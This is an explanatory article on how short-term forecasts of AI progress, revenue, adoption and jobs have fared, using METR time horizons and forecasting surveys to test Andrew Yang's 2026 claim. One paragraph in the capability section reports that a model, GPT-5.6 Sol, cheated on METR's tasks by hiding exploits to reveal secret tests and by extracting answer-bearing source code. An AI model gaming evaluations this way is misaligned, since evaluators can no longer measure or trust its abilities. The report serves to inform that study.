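# Short-term forecasts of AI progress and adoption: how they have fared, and why fast growth often slows

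## What does it mean to say that six months of AI will outstrip ten years?

Short-term forecasts of AI progress are predictions, over about six to eighteen months, of what AI systems will be able to do, how much companies will earn from them, how many people will use them or how they will affect the economy. Executives, investors, politicians and researchers have made many since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the dates are close enough that anyone can check the results. Some promised breakthroughs never came, and progress continued after some critics said it had plateaued.

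One of the boldest forecasts came from Andrew Yang, an American entrepreneur who sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020 and campaigned largely on a warning about automation. In March 2026 he told CNBC's morning programme Squawk Box that people at an AI conference he had just attended "out west" had told him that the progress AI would make over the following six months "outstrips" that of the previous ten years. The reason he gave was that "the rate of change is on a hockey stick and heading up." A hockey stick is a curve that stays nearly flat for a long time and then turns sharply upward. Angelo (2026), in *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*, reported the remark for Fortune on March 13; Yang had been arguing that the United States should tax AI instead of wages. CNBC dated its podcast with the interview, *Anthropic’s Fight & The AI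 Job Revolution* (2026), March 11. Counting from that date, the six months ended around September 11, 2026, and the ten years began in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

The forecast is second-hand, and Yang, as quoted, named neither the conference nor the people he had talked to. According to the news site The American Bazaar, what surprised him came from companies that develop AI tools. Such companies have something to gain if the field seems to be moving fast. Yang's own forecasts were about jobs and covered longer periods. In February, as Fore (2026) reported, he expected millions of white-collar workers to lose their jobs within 12 to 18 months, and after the conference he shortened his timeline for disruption to 12 months. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya had already made a claim similar to the six-month one in April 2023.

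### Four things the claim could be about

Yang did not specify what quantity he was comparing. In the same interview, he went from the "rate of change" to a company selling autonomous coding tools, whose revenue he put at 100 times its level a year before. He then turned, as quoted in Moneywise's *‘Holy cow!’: Andrew Yang warns ‘American way’ is being destroyed* (2026), to the corporate technology budgets that such tools could consume and the falling employment of recent computer science graduates. These quantities are measured in different units, and one can rise sharply while another barely changes.

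AI capability is the hardest of them to measure. The best-known attempt is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It runs an AI on the same tasks, fits a curve of the AI's success rate against human working time, and uses the curve to find the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. A two-hour time horizon therefore describes how difficult the work is, though it is often misread as how long the AI can work unattended. Epoch AI, a research group, instead combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

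Measures of capability can differ widely. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons that others had extrapolated from ECI scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. For the same models, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Results also depend a good deal on whether a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In the same update, METR found that gains on some other tasks were still exponential.

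Revenue is easier to count, but it depends on prices, and its growth rate depends on where a company started. A firm that goes from $1 million to $100 million in a year has grown 100-fold, and growing that fast for another year would take it to $10 billion. Yang qualified his claim with "if that continues."

Use is a third measure, separate from revenue, because a few heavy customers can bring in a lot of money while most firms buy nothing. Effects on the economy, such as lost jobs or higher output, tend to have several causes. Angelo's article mentions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

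### Growth, scales and ceilings

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage per unit of time. Suppose a service has 100 users and gains 10% a month. It will have 110 after one month, 121 after two and about 314 after a year. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double at its current rate of growth, is a little over seven months.

Anything that doubles every T months multiplies by 2^(12/T) in a year, so small differences in doubling time matter more than they seem to. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this formula to AI time horizons, which grow about 3 times a year if they double every seven months and about 10 times if they double every three and a half.

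A quantity that doubles ten times grows from 1 to 1,024. On a linear scale, where each centimetre stands for the same amount, the last doubling takes up half the height of the chart and the first five together take up about 3%, so the curve looks like a hockey stick. A chart drawn five doublings earlier, ending at 32, would also have looked flat at the start and steep at the end. The bend comes from the linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, each centimetre stands for the same multiple, so every doubling takes up equal height and exponential growth is a straight line.

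If the line bends upward on a logarithmic scale too, the growth rate itself has risen. METR reported a possible case in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Newsroom America, METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

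Logarithmic scales can also mislead because equal multiples need not be equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

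"Outstrip" can compare either amounts gained or multiples of growth. Suppose a quantity has doubled every six months for ten years, rising from 1 to 1,048,576. It gained 1,048,575 over those ten years and will gain 1,048,576 over the next six months. Measured by amount gained, the next six months will outstrip the last ten years, and the same will be true after each further doubling, even though the doubling time never shortens. In multiples, however, the quantity grew about a million-fold over the ten years and will only double in the next six months. To match the decade's multiple in six months, it would have to double every nine days. Yang's wording fits both readings, although the reason he gave, a rate of change that is "heading up", suggests more than steady doubling.

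An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out nearly exponential but slows as it nears a ceiling, such as the number of possible users. The table shows three invented services that each start with 1 million users and at first double, or nearly double, every year.

| Year | Users, ceiling of 100 million | Users, ceiling of 1 billion | Users, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
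| 3 | 7.5 million | 7.9 million | 8 million |
| 6 | 39 million | 60 million | 64 million |
| 9 | 84 million | 339 million | 512 million |

In year 3 the three services are within about 6% of one another, so an ordinary counting error could hide the difference. METR gives this kind of difficulty as a reason for not fitting an S-curve to its time horizons. It had seen no sign of a slowdown, and when the data cover only the early part of the curve, tiny changes in them produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

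### Money, users and yardsticks

AI companies often report a run rate, or annualized revenue, which is the revenue of a recent short period, usually a month, multiplied up to a year. Recognized revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules. Suppose a company takes in $100 million in January and grows 10% a month. By December it takes in $285 million, so its run rate is $3.4 billion, but its recognized revenue for the year is $2.1 billion. Both figures are correct, but the gap between them widens with faster growth, so comparing one company's run rate with another's recognized revenue is misleading. The investor Tunguz, in *How Large is the AI Circle?*, puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Four times that is about $67 billion, more than the company took in over the preceding twelve months, because the earlier quarters were smaller.

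The adoption rate is the share of firms or people who report using a technology at a given time. If 180 of 1,000 firms in a survey use AI, the rate is 18%. It can double to 36% and again to 72%, but it can't double a third time because it can't exceed 100%. Spending per firm has no such limit, so revenue can keep climbing after adoption has flattened.

Judging a forecast also requires a base rate, which is how often the outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. If 50 software companies grew tenfold in a year and 5 of them did it again the next year, the base rate for a repeat is 10%. Much of the argument is then about the reference class, meaning which past cases count as comparable. If 10 of the 50 companies sold to large corporations, and 4 of those 10 repeated, the base rate for that kind of company is 40%.

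A naive forecast is a simple rule that takes no insight. Suppose sales rose from 100 to 150 last year. "No change" gives 150 for next year, and "same growth as before" gives 225. An expert predicts 200, and actual sales are 230. Her error of 30 is much smaller than the first rule's error of 80 but larger than the second's error of 5. A reader who saw only her error could not judge how good her forecast was.

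### Six months as a test

A forecaster who is wrong about 2050 will probably never have to answer for it, but when a six-month forecast comes due, people still remember who made it. Twenty such forecasts fit into a decade, which is enough for a track record. Sometimes a forecast can be judged even before it comes due. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast how capable AI would be by the end of that year. In February Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecast was too low. She no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months.

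Six months provide very little data. Companies release their best models at irregular intervals, and a model delayed from September 10 to September 12 would fall outside Yang's six months. METR also doesn't measure every model. By May 8, 2026, it had added time horizons for three models since the interview (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview) and had none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

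The measurements METR does publish are rough. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the typical error at about a factor of two in either direction. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows 2.8-fold in six. If the first measurement is double the true value and the last is half the true value, that growth looks like a decline of about 30%. If the errors are reversed, it looks like an 11-fold increase.

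This is the worst case, because METR gives different models the same tasks, which cancels part of the error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human completion times in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, even though a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is reassuring about a trend across years of models, but less so about a period with only a few.

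The tasks used to measure progress also change over time. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the new tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks; for the rest, METR used estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated", and by May METR was marking every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable, so a model with a 20-hour time horizon could look much the same as one with a 60-hour horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's update with far longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on November 20, ten weeks after Yang's six months had ended.

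## Did the six months after March 2026 outstrip the ten years before?

Yang's claim is easier to satisfy if growth is measured in amounts rather than multiples, and whether it holds then depends only on the doubling time. If a quantity stands at 1 today and doubles every D years, it will reach 2^(0.5/D) in six months, a gain of 2^(0.5/D) − 1. Ten years ago it stood at 2^(−10/D), so it gained 1 − 2^(−10/D) over the decade. The claim holds if the six-month gain is larger than the ten-year gain.

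A quantity that doubles at least once a year grows more than a thousandfold in ten years, so the past decade added nearly all of its current level. To add as much again in six months, it has to double. This requires a growth rate of at least fourfold a year, which is 41% a quarter or 12% a month.

With a doubling time of seven months, the next half-year adds 0.81 times today's level, and the claim fails. For time horizons, whether the claim held in March 2026 depends on where the trend line starts. METR's trend since 2023 has a doubling time of 131 days, which adds about 1.6 times the current level, so the claim holds comfortably. Its trend since 2019 has a doubling time of 196 days, which adds 0.91 times the current level, so the claim narrowly fails. Its trend since 2024 has a doubling time of 89 days, which adds 3.2 times the current level, so the claim holds.

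This test works even if growth wasn't smooth. If a quantity was close to zero in March 2016, its ten-year gain is about equal to its level in March 2026, so it would have to roughly double in six months to beat that gain. Some measures can't double. For example, an AI that already scores 60% on an exam can't gain another 60 points, so the claim can't be true for that exam.

### What an extra hour is worth

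Measured in hours of time horizon, Yang's claim would already have been true if made in March 2025 or September 2025. METR's revised figures put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at 60 minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August of that year, at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The longest time horizon more than tripled each time, so each gain exceeded the total gain of the ten years before it.

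Measured in hours, AI time horizons grew more in about ten weeks than in all the time before. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Opus 4.6 came only two and a half months later and added about 400 minutes.

Few people would describe the start of 2026 that way, because an extra hour does not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Fithian found that difficulty for an AI rises roughly in step with the logarithm of human working time, apart from a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so each doubling of task length adds about the same amount of difficulty. If the time horizon doubles at a steady pace, the difficulty that AIs can handle also rises at a steady pace, and six months contain one twentieth of a decade's progress. Progress measured in hours therefore passes Yang's test, but the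 same models' progress on the same tasks falls far short of it when measured in difficulty.

The right unit depends on the question. An employer deciding how much work to hand over to AI has reason to count hours, since a 24-hour job costs twice as much in wages as a 12-hour one. For someone asking how much better AI has become, difficulty seems the more natural scale. Yang was talking about jobs, which favours hours, but he passed the claim on as a statement about how fast AI itself is changing, and the case for hours is weak for a claim of that kind.

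The bar is far higher if progress is measured in multiples. On a logarithmic scale, progress would have to climb twenty times as steeply as it did on average over the decade. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three years before the interview, with a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Opus 4.6's was about 200 times as long. Repeating that three-year gain in six months would have required a time horizon of some 2,500 hours by September, more than a year of full-time work. Some measures have no ten-year multiple because they started at zero. Anthropic, for example, was founded in 2021 and so had no revenue in 2016.

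### Where the hockey stick bends

Yang justified the claim by saying that the rate of change was "on a hockey stick". An exponential curve only seems to bend because it is drawn on a linear scale, and where it seems to bend depends on the chart. One way to locate the bend is to find where the curve climbs at 45 degrees on a square chart with zero at the bottom and today's value at the top. If the chart covers W years and the quantity doubles every D years, the bend lies D × log₂(0.69 × W/D) years before today. For a quantity that doubles every six months, a ten-year chart ending in March 2026 bends in about April 2024, a four-year chart around December 2024, and a two-year chart around June 2025. Making the chart twice as tall as it is wide moves the bend six months earlier. Redrawing the ten-year chart in March 2027 moves the bend to April 2025.

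So whenever someone looks at a ten-year chart of such a quantity, growth will always appear to have taken off about two years earlier. That may describe the chart accurately, but it adds nothing to what the doubling time already implies about the future.

If progress is measured in multiples, the claim requires the pace to increase twentyfold, and even the possible acceleration at Anthropic falls far short of that. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3 times.

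### The score by September

The table compares absolute gains, which is the reading most favourable to Yang. A "yes" means the measure gained more between mid-March and mid-September 2026 than in the ten years before.

| Measure | March 2026 | September 2026 | Gain over the ten years before | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon (50% success) | about 12 hours | at least 16 hours, the limit of METR's tasks | about 12 hours | Cannot be scored; probably yes |
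| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | no figure | no figure | no figure | Cannot be scored directly; probably no for Anthropic's models |
| Anthropic's run rate | about $26 billion (estimate) | about $73 billion (estimate) | about $26 billion | Yes |
| OpenAI's run rate | no comparable figure | no comparable figure | no comparable figure | Cannot be scored |
| Share of US firms using AI | 17–20% | no figure; 19.8% in early May | at most 20 points | Almost certainly no |
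| Employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs | 13% (August 2025) | 19% (August 2026) | about 13 points | No |
| Open mathematical problems solved by AI | no agreed count | no agreed count | no agreed count | Cannot be scored |
| Best AI score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 35 of 42 | 42 of 42 | 35 points | No |

### Capability

For the time horizon, the answer depends on whether the best model passed about 24 hours by mid-September. The starting value, set by Opus 4.6, is uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that METR first estimated it at about 14.5 hours, then corrected this to about 12 in March. With the uncorrected figure, the threshold would be 29 hours. Errors in the human working times matter less because they largely cancel out between the two dates. For example, when ErnestScribbler accounted for people's failed attempts at the tasks, all the time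 horizons rose, by 28–47%.

The end value is the bigger problem. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks in the spring. In June METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, and METR (2026) reported that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. On one task GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. On another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The resulting time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts, so its evaluation of a strong model midway through the six months did not produce a number that could settle the question.

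The November update by Kinniment and colleagues suggests that the answer would have been yes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. Starting from 12 hours, that pace gives 38 hours after six months, well above the bar. The comparison is loose, since METR had added new tasks and had mostly estimated the human working times. But the claim would fail only if the doubling time were more than six months instead of 3.6.

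The update gives only grades for work without a checkable answer, such as designing evaluations for METR. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on that task, while Faisal notes that every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That looks like progress, but nobody can say how many such steps the previous ten years contained.

Naam extrapolates from ECI scores to a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on September 1. METR had put Opus 4.6 at about one hour at that success rate, so on this basis the time horizon grew more than twentyfold, easily enough for the claim to hold. But an extrapolation can't confirm the trend it is based on. Naam compares the 26.7 hours with OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the equivalent figure is about 12 minutes and grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implies. If real work inside AI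 companies is the right measure, nothing published shows that the claim came true.

The ECI has no value for 2016, and the available evidence is about its rate of change at one company, but that is enough for a rough answer. At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic's models would gain in six months what used to take them twelve. At three times the earlier pace, the top of METR's interval, they would gain what used to take eighteen. The earlier period, from March 2024 to October 2025, lasted nineteen months. Six months at the faster pace therefore brought less progress on this scale than those nineteen months, and so less than the ten years before March 2026.

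Progress may not have been even. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models, whose recent trend is 29 points a year, or 14 to 15 points in six months. A single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fitted the data quite well. If a large jump fell within Yang's six months, they contained more than an average half-year's progress, but the jump would have to be very large to make up for all the progress before March 2024.

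The ECI and the time horizon lead to opposite conclusions about roughly the same progress. When the ECI rises steadily, the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, so a model that looks like one more step on the index can look like a very large jump when measured in hours.

In mathematics, too, the answer depends on the measure. Over the summer of 2026, AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers verified. These results were probably more important than what AI had done in mathematics in the previous ten years, but it is hard to say whether they were more numerous, because that depends on what counts as an open question. AI had already solved a number of minor problems by March, including several from the long list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a simple count would treat each of those as equal to a result that specialists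 had wanted for decades.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, is scored out of 42 points. In 2025 the best AI systems solved five of its six problems and scored 35. In July 2026 several systems scored the full 42, a gain of 7 points, compared with 35 in the years before. Yang's claim could not have come true on this measure, because the best systems were already scoring more than half the available points.

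### Revenue and use

Anthropic's revenue run rate grew by an estimated $47 billion in the six months after March 2026, against about $26 billion in the company's whole history until then. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, puts the run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, $65 billion in July 2026 and $80 billion at the end of October. It gives no figure for March, but the company's recognized revenue for the first quarter was $4.7 billion. If revenue grew by a constant percentage each month from December's level, March brought in about $2.1 billion, for a run rate of about $26 billion. A straight line between July and October gives about $73 billion for mid-September.

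The claim could still hold even if the estimate for March were well off. It would fail only if the run rate had already exceeded $36 billion, which would have required about $3 billion of revenue in March. Revenue in January and February would then have had to be barely higher than in December, before jumping suddenly in March.

The answer is the same for recognized revenue. Anthropic recognized $28.5 billion from April to September 2026, a period that begins two weeks later than Yang's six months, and $9.3 billion in the five quarters before that. Its sales before 2025 were too small to make up the difference.

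The percentage growth rate, however, was "heading up" when Yang spoke but had fallen by two thirds from its peak by the time his six months ended. Sacra's figures imply that revenue grew 132% in the first quarter of 2026 over the quarter before, 144% in the second and 47% in the third. The third quarter's growth is only just above the 41% that the claim requires, and the run rate's 23% rise from July to October is below it. For the same claim to hold for the six months from July, Anthropic's run rate would have to reach $130 billion in January 2027.

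OpenAI's row is blank because testing the claim requires run rates for both dates, calculated the same way. A company of OpenAI's size could grow very fast and still not meet the claim. Tripling in a year at a steady rate, for example, means growing 73% in six months.

Use by businesses moved much less. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) draws on a survey, conducted every two weeks, of whether companies have used AI. From mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, the share that reported having used it stayed between 17% and 20%. In November 2025 the bureau had widened its question from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function, so no consistent series goes back even a few years. The lack of a longer series hardly matters here, because the ten-year gain can't exceed the present level.

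For the claim to hold, the share of businesses using AI would have had to reach at least 34% by September. In early May, 37% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, so the rate across all businesses, including those with four employees or fewer, would have had to come close to that of the largest firms within months. Only 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI in six months' time. Use rose among firms with at least 20 employees, but the bureau found no significant change among smaller firms, which are far more numerous.

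Anthropic's revenue could nearly triple, even as the share of firms using AI barely moved, because existing customers were spending more. Sacra reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much in total, even counting those who had left. About 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, and they accounted for 74% of revenue. Yang heard his forecast at an AI conference, where people were more likely to know those customers than to know a typical American business.

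### Jobs

Yang was mainly concerned about jobs, where the evidence for his forecast is weakest. Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported in August in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In the first version of their research, in August 2025, they had already put the relative decline at 13%. If the two figures are comparable, the gap widened by 6 points in a year. Even if all of that widening happened after mid-March 2026, it would be less than half the decline reported in 2025.

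Some doubt remains because a study published in August can't cover September, and employers may take months to act on what a new model can do. A company that bought coding tools in June might hire fewer graduates the following spring. Such delayed effects could support a forecast about the eventual effects of six months of AI progress, but not the one Yang reported, which was about what people would see within those six months.

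The official US unemployment rate is a poor test because its net change over the decade was so small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 5.0% in March 2016 and between 4% and 5% at the start of 2026, with a peak of 14.8% in April 2020, early in the pandemic. A rise of one percentage point by September 2026 would have exceeded that net change, whether AI, interest rates or an ordinary recession had caused it.

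## How accurate have year-ahead forecasts of AI capability been?

Yang named no quantity, so parts of his claim can never be checked. Other forecasters have named a benchmark, a date and often a probability. Most of those who did so in 2021 and 2022 greatly underestimated progress. Forecasts for 2025 were much closer, and a few were too high. Cotra, who placed third among more than 400 forecasters for 2025, then published an estimate for 2026 that looked too low seven weeks later.

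### How a forecast gets a score

Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, which are written rules for what counts as the outcome, and small details in them can change the result. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) accepted only an AI's first attempt at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Working programmers can't see the hidden tests, so they can't submit five answers and keep the one that passes. OpenAI had just announced a score of 71.7% for its model o3, but according to the organisers this was the best of five attempts, so it did not count.

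The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three years earlier a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records on general forecasting questions, had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%. Their Brier score was 0.977², or 0.95. Experts gave it 8.6% and scored 0.84. A single surprise can give a careful forecaster a bad score, so scores are worth comparing only as averages over many questions.

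When the answer is a number, forecasters usually give a median and a range. An 80% interval should contain the result about 80% of the time. If it does so only half the time, the forecaster is overconfident. Another check is to compare the forecast with a naive one, such as "no change".

### The surprises of 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four AI benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the forecasts with the actual scores as of June 30, 2022. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the best AI had scored 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Forecasters had given scores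 this high a very low probability on both benchmarks. AI improved somewhat faster than forecast at recognizing videos, and somewhat more slowly at recognizing deliberately distorted images.

Part of the error on MATH was due to timing. The 50.3% came from one system, Minerva, which Google published on the date the forecasts were for. Had Google published it a day later, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Still, the forecasters had given almost no probability to such a large jump. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter on some questions, but Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, did little better without this limit. Steinhardt had paid the team about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

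Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and they held up. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH score reached 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his distribution, and that the MMLU score was at his 66th percentile. He had listed the improvements researchers might make and estimated how much each would add. He forgot that companies usually also train larger models on more data, but most of the improvements he listed happened. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU for the second year. Their median of 72.5% was below the 74.2% that Steinhardt thought combining two existing systems could achieve.

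A larger contest in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the contest's 172 questions that have answers so far. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave the observed outcomes on those four a probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups came closest on the reading-comprehension test QuALITY, but superforecasters still gave the observed outcome only 20.1% and experts 43.5%.

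Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about some other technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually were.

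Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat the simple rules of predicting "no change" or extending the existing trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate, perhaps enough to beat "no change" but not enough to beat the trend. As the Forecasting Research Institute points out, many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, which favours both rules. "No change" would be a poor forecast for AI benchmarks, where scores seldom stay the same for a year.

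### The survey for 2025

Binksmith and his colleagues ran their survey for AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025. The 421 respondents could skip any question. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results in January 2026, most had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so one might expect the group to overestimate short-term progress.

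| Benchmark | Content | Starting score given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems; 1 equals an expert's reference solution | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
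| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was closer to the actual result than an assumption of no change, mostly by a wide margin. On OSWorld, assuming no change would have been wrong by 48 points, while the median was wrong by 13. The margin was narrow only on SWE-bench Verified, where assuming no change from o3's 71.7% would have been wrong by 9 points and the median was wrong by 7.

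The results themselves are a little uncertain. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. Epoch AI first put the year's best OSWorld score at 66.3% and later corrected it. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and comes from Gemini 3 Pro, because nobody had tested two other strong models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

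The near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median was roughly 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. Pooling the two groups gave a median within a point of the actual result.

Respondents could also add 80% intervals. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these intervals contained the result, which is close to the intended 80% and far better than Hypermind's forecasters did in 2021. Respondents did worse on revenue. The benchmark findings also rest on only five outcomes from one year, however many people made forecasts.

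Their forecasts of OpenAI's own danger ratings were less accurate. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, 65% for the same change in autonomy, and 30% that it would raise its rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Most of that comes from the weapons question, which Binksmith and colleagues had expected in May 2025 to leave unresolved because OpenAI had replaced its rating system. Without that question, the average falls to 0.14.

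### Starting values and ceilings

The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Cotra notes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks Anthropic ran, out of 40 in the benchmark. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave and found two likely mistakes. Some argued that the tasks were hard but did not extrapolate from past scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

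The survey also gave an out-of-date figure of 35% for the best score so far, because the organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

On SWE-bench Verified, the starting value was instead too high. Many respondents saw o3's 71.7%, while the best score under the survey's rules at the end of December was 62%. They also had sensible reasons for optimism. Programming problems suited the new models that reason at length before answering, companies were training specifically for this benchmark, and scores tend to rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve.

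But a score of 88% was probably close to the ceiling. Between 5% and 10% of the problems seem to contain errors. Only 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI had run, so the median forecast required a single model to do better than all of them combined. Forecasters couldn't have known that figure in 2024, and the analysts doubt that faulty problems alone explain the result of 81%. On RE-Bench, by contrast, forecasters could have calculated the maximum in advance. The best possible scores on each task average 1.82, and some respondents forecast more than that.

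A benchmark can also have a lower practical limit than its difficulty labels suggest. Epoch AI's analyst had expected the best FrontierMath score to pass 50% comfortably in 2025, and thought even 75% was reasonable, because about three quarters of the problems were labeled undergraduate or graduate level. But the labels did not reliably indicate which problems AI could solve. He also thinks he read too much into o3's sudden jump.

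Jumps like that are hardest to foresee on new benchmarks, which have no trend to extrapolate. FrontierMath was less than two months old when o3 raised the best score twelvefold. A reader of Steinhardt's first review recalled that the best score on the language test LAMBADA rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A very low first score may only mean that few people have tried the benchmark. But these are the memorable cases, and a fair base rate would also include benchmarks that stayed hard.

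### How METR measures a trend

A time horizon avoids some of these problems because it has no fixed maximum, as long as METR can keep adding longer tasks. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. METR times professionals, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 6 and 24 hours average to 12 hours rather than 15.

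The AI then makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the time horizon and k determines how steeply success falls off. At t = h the chance is 50%, whatever the value of k.

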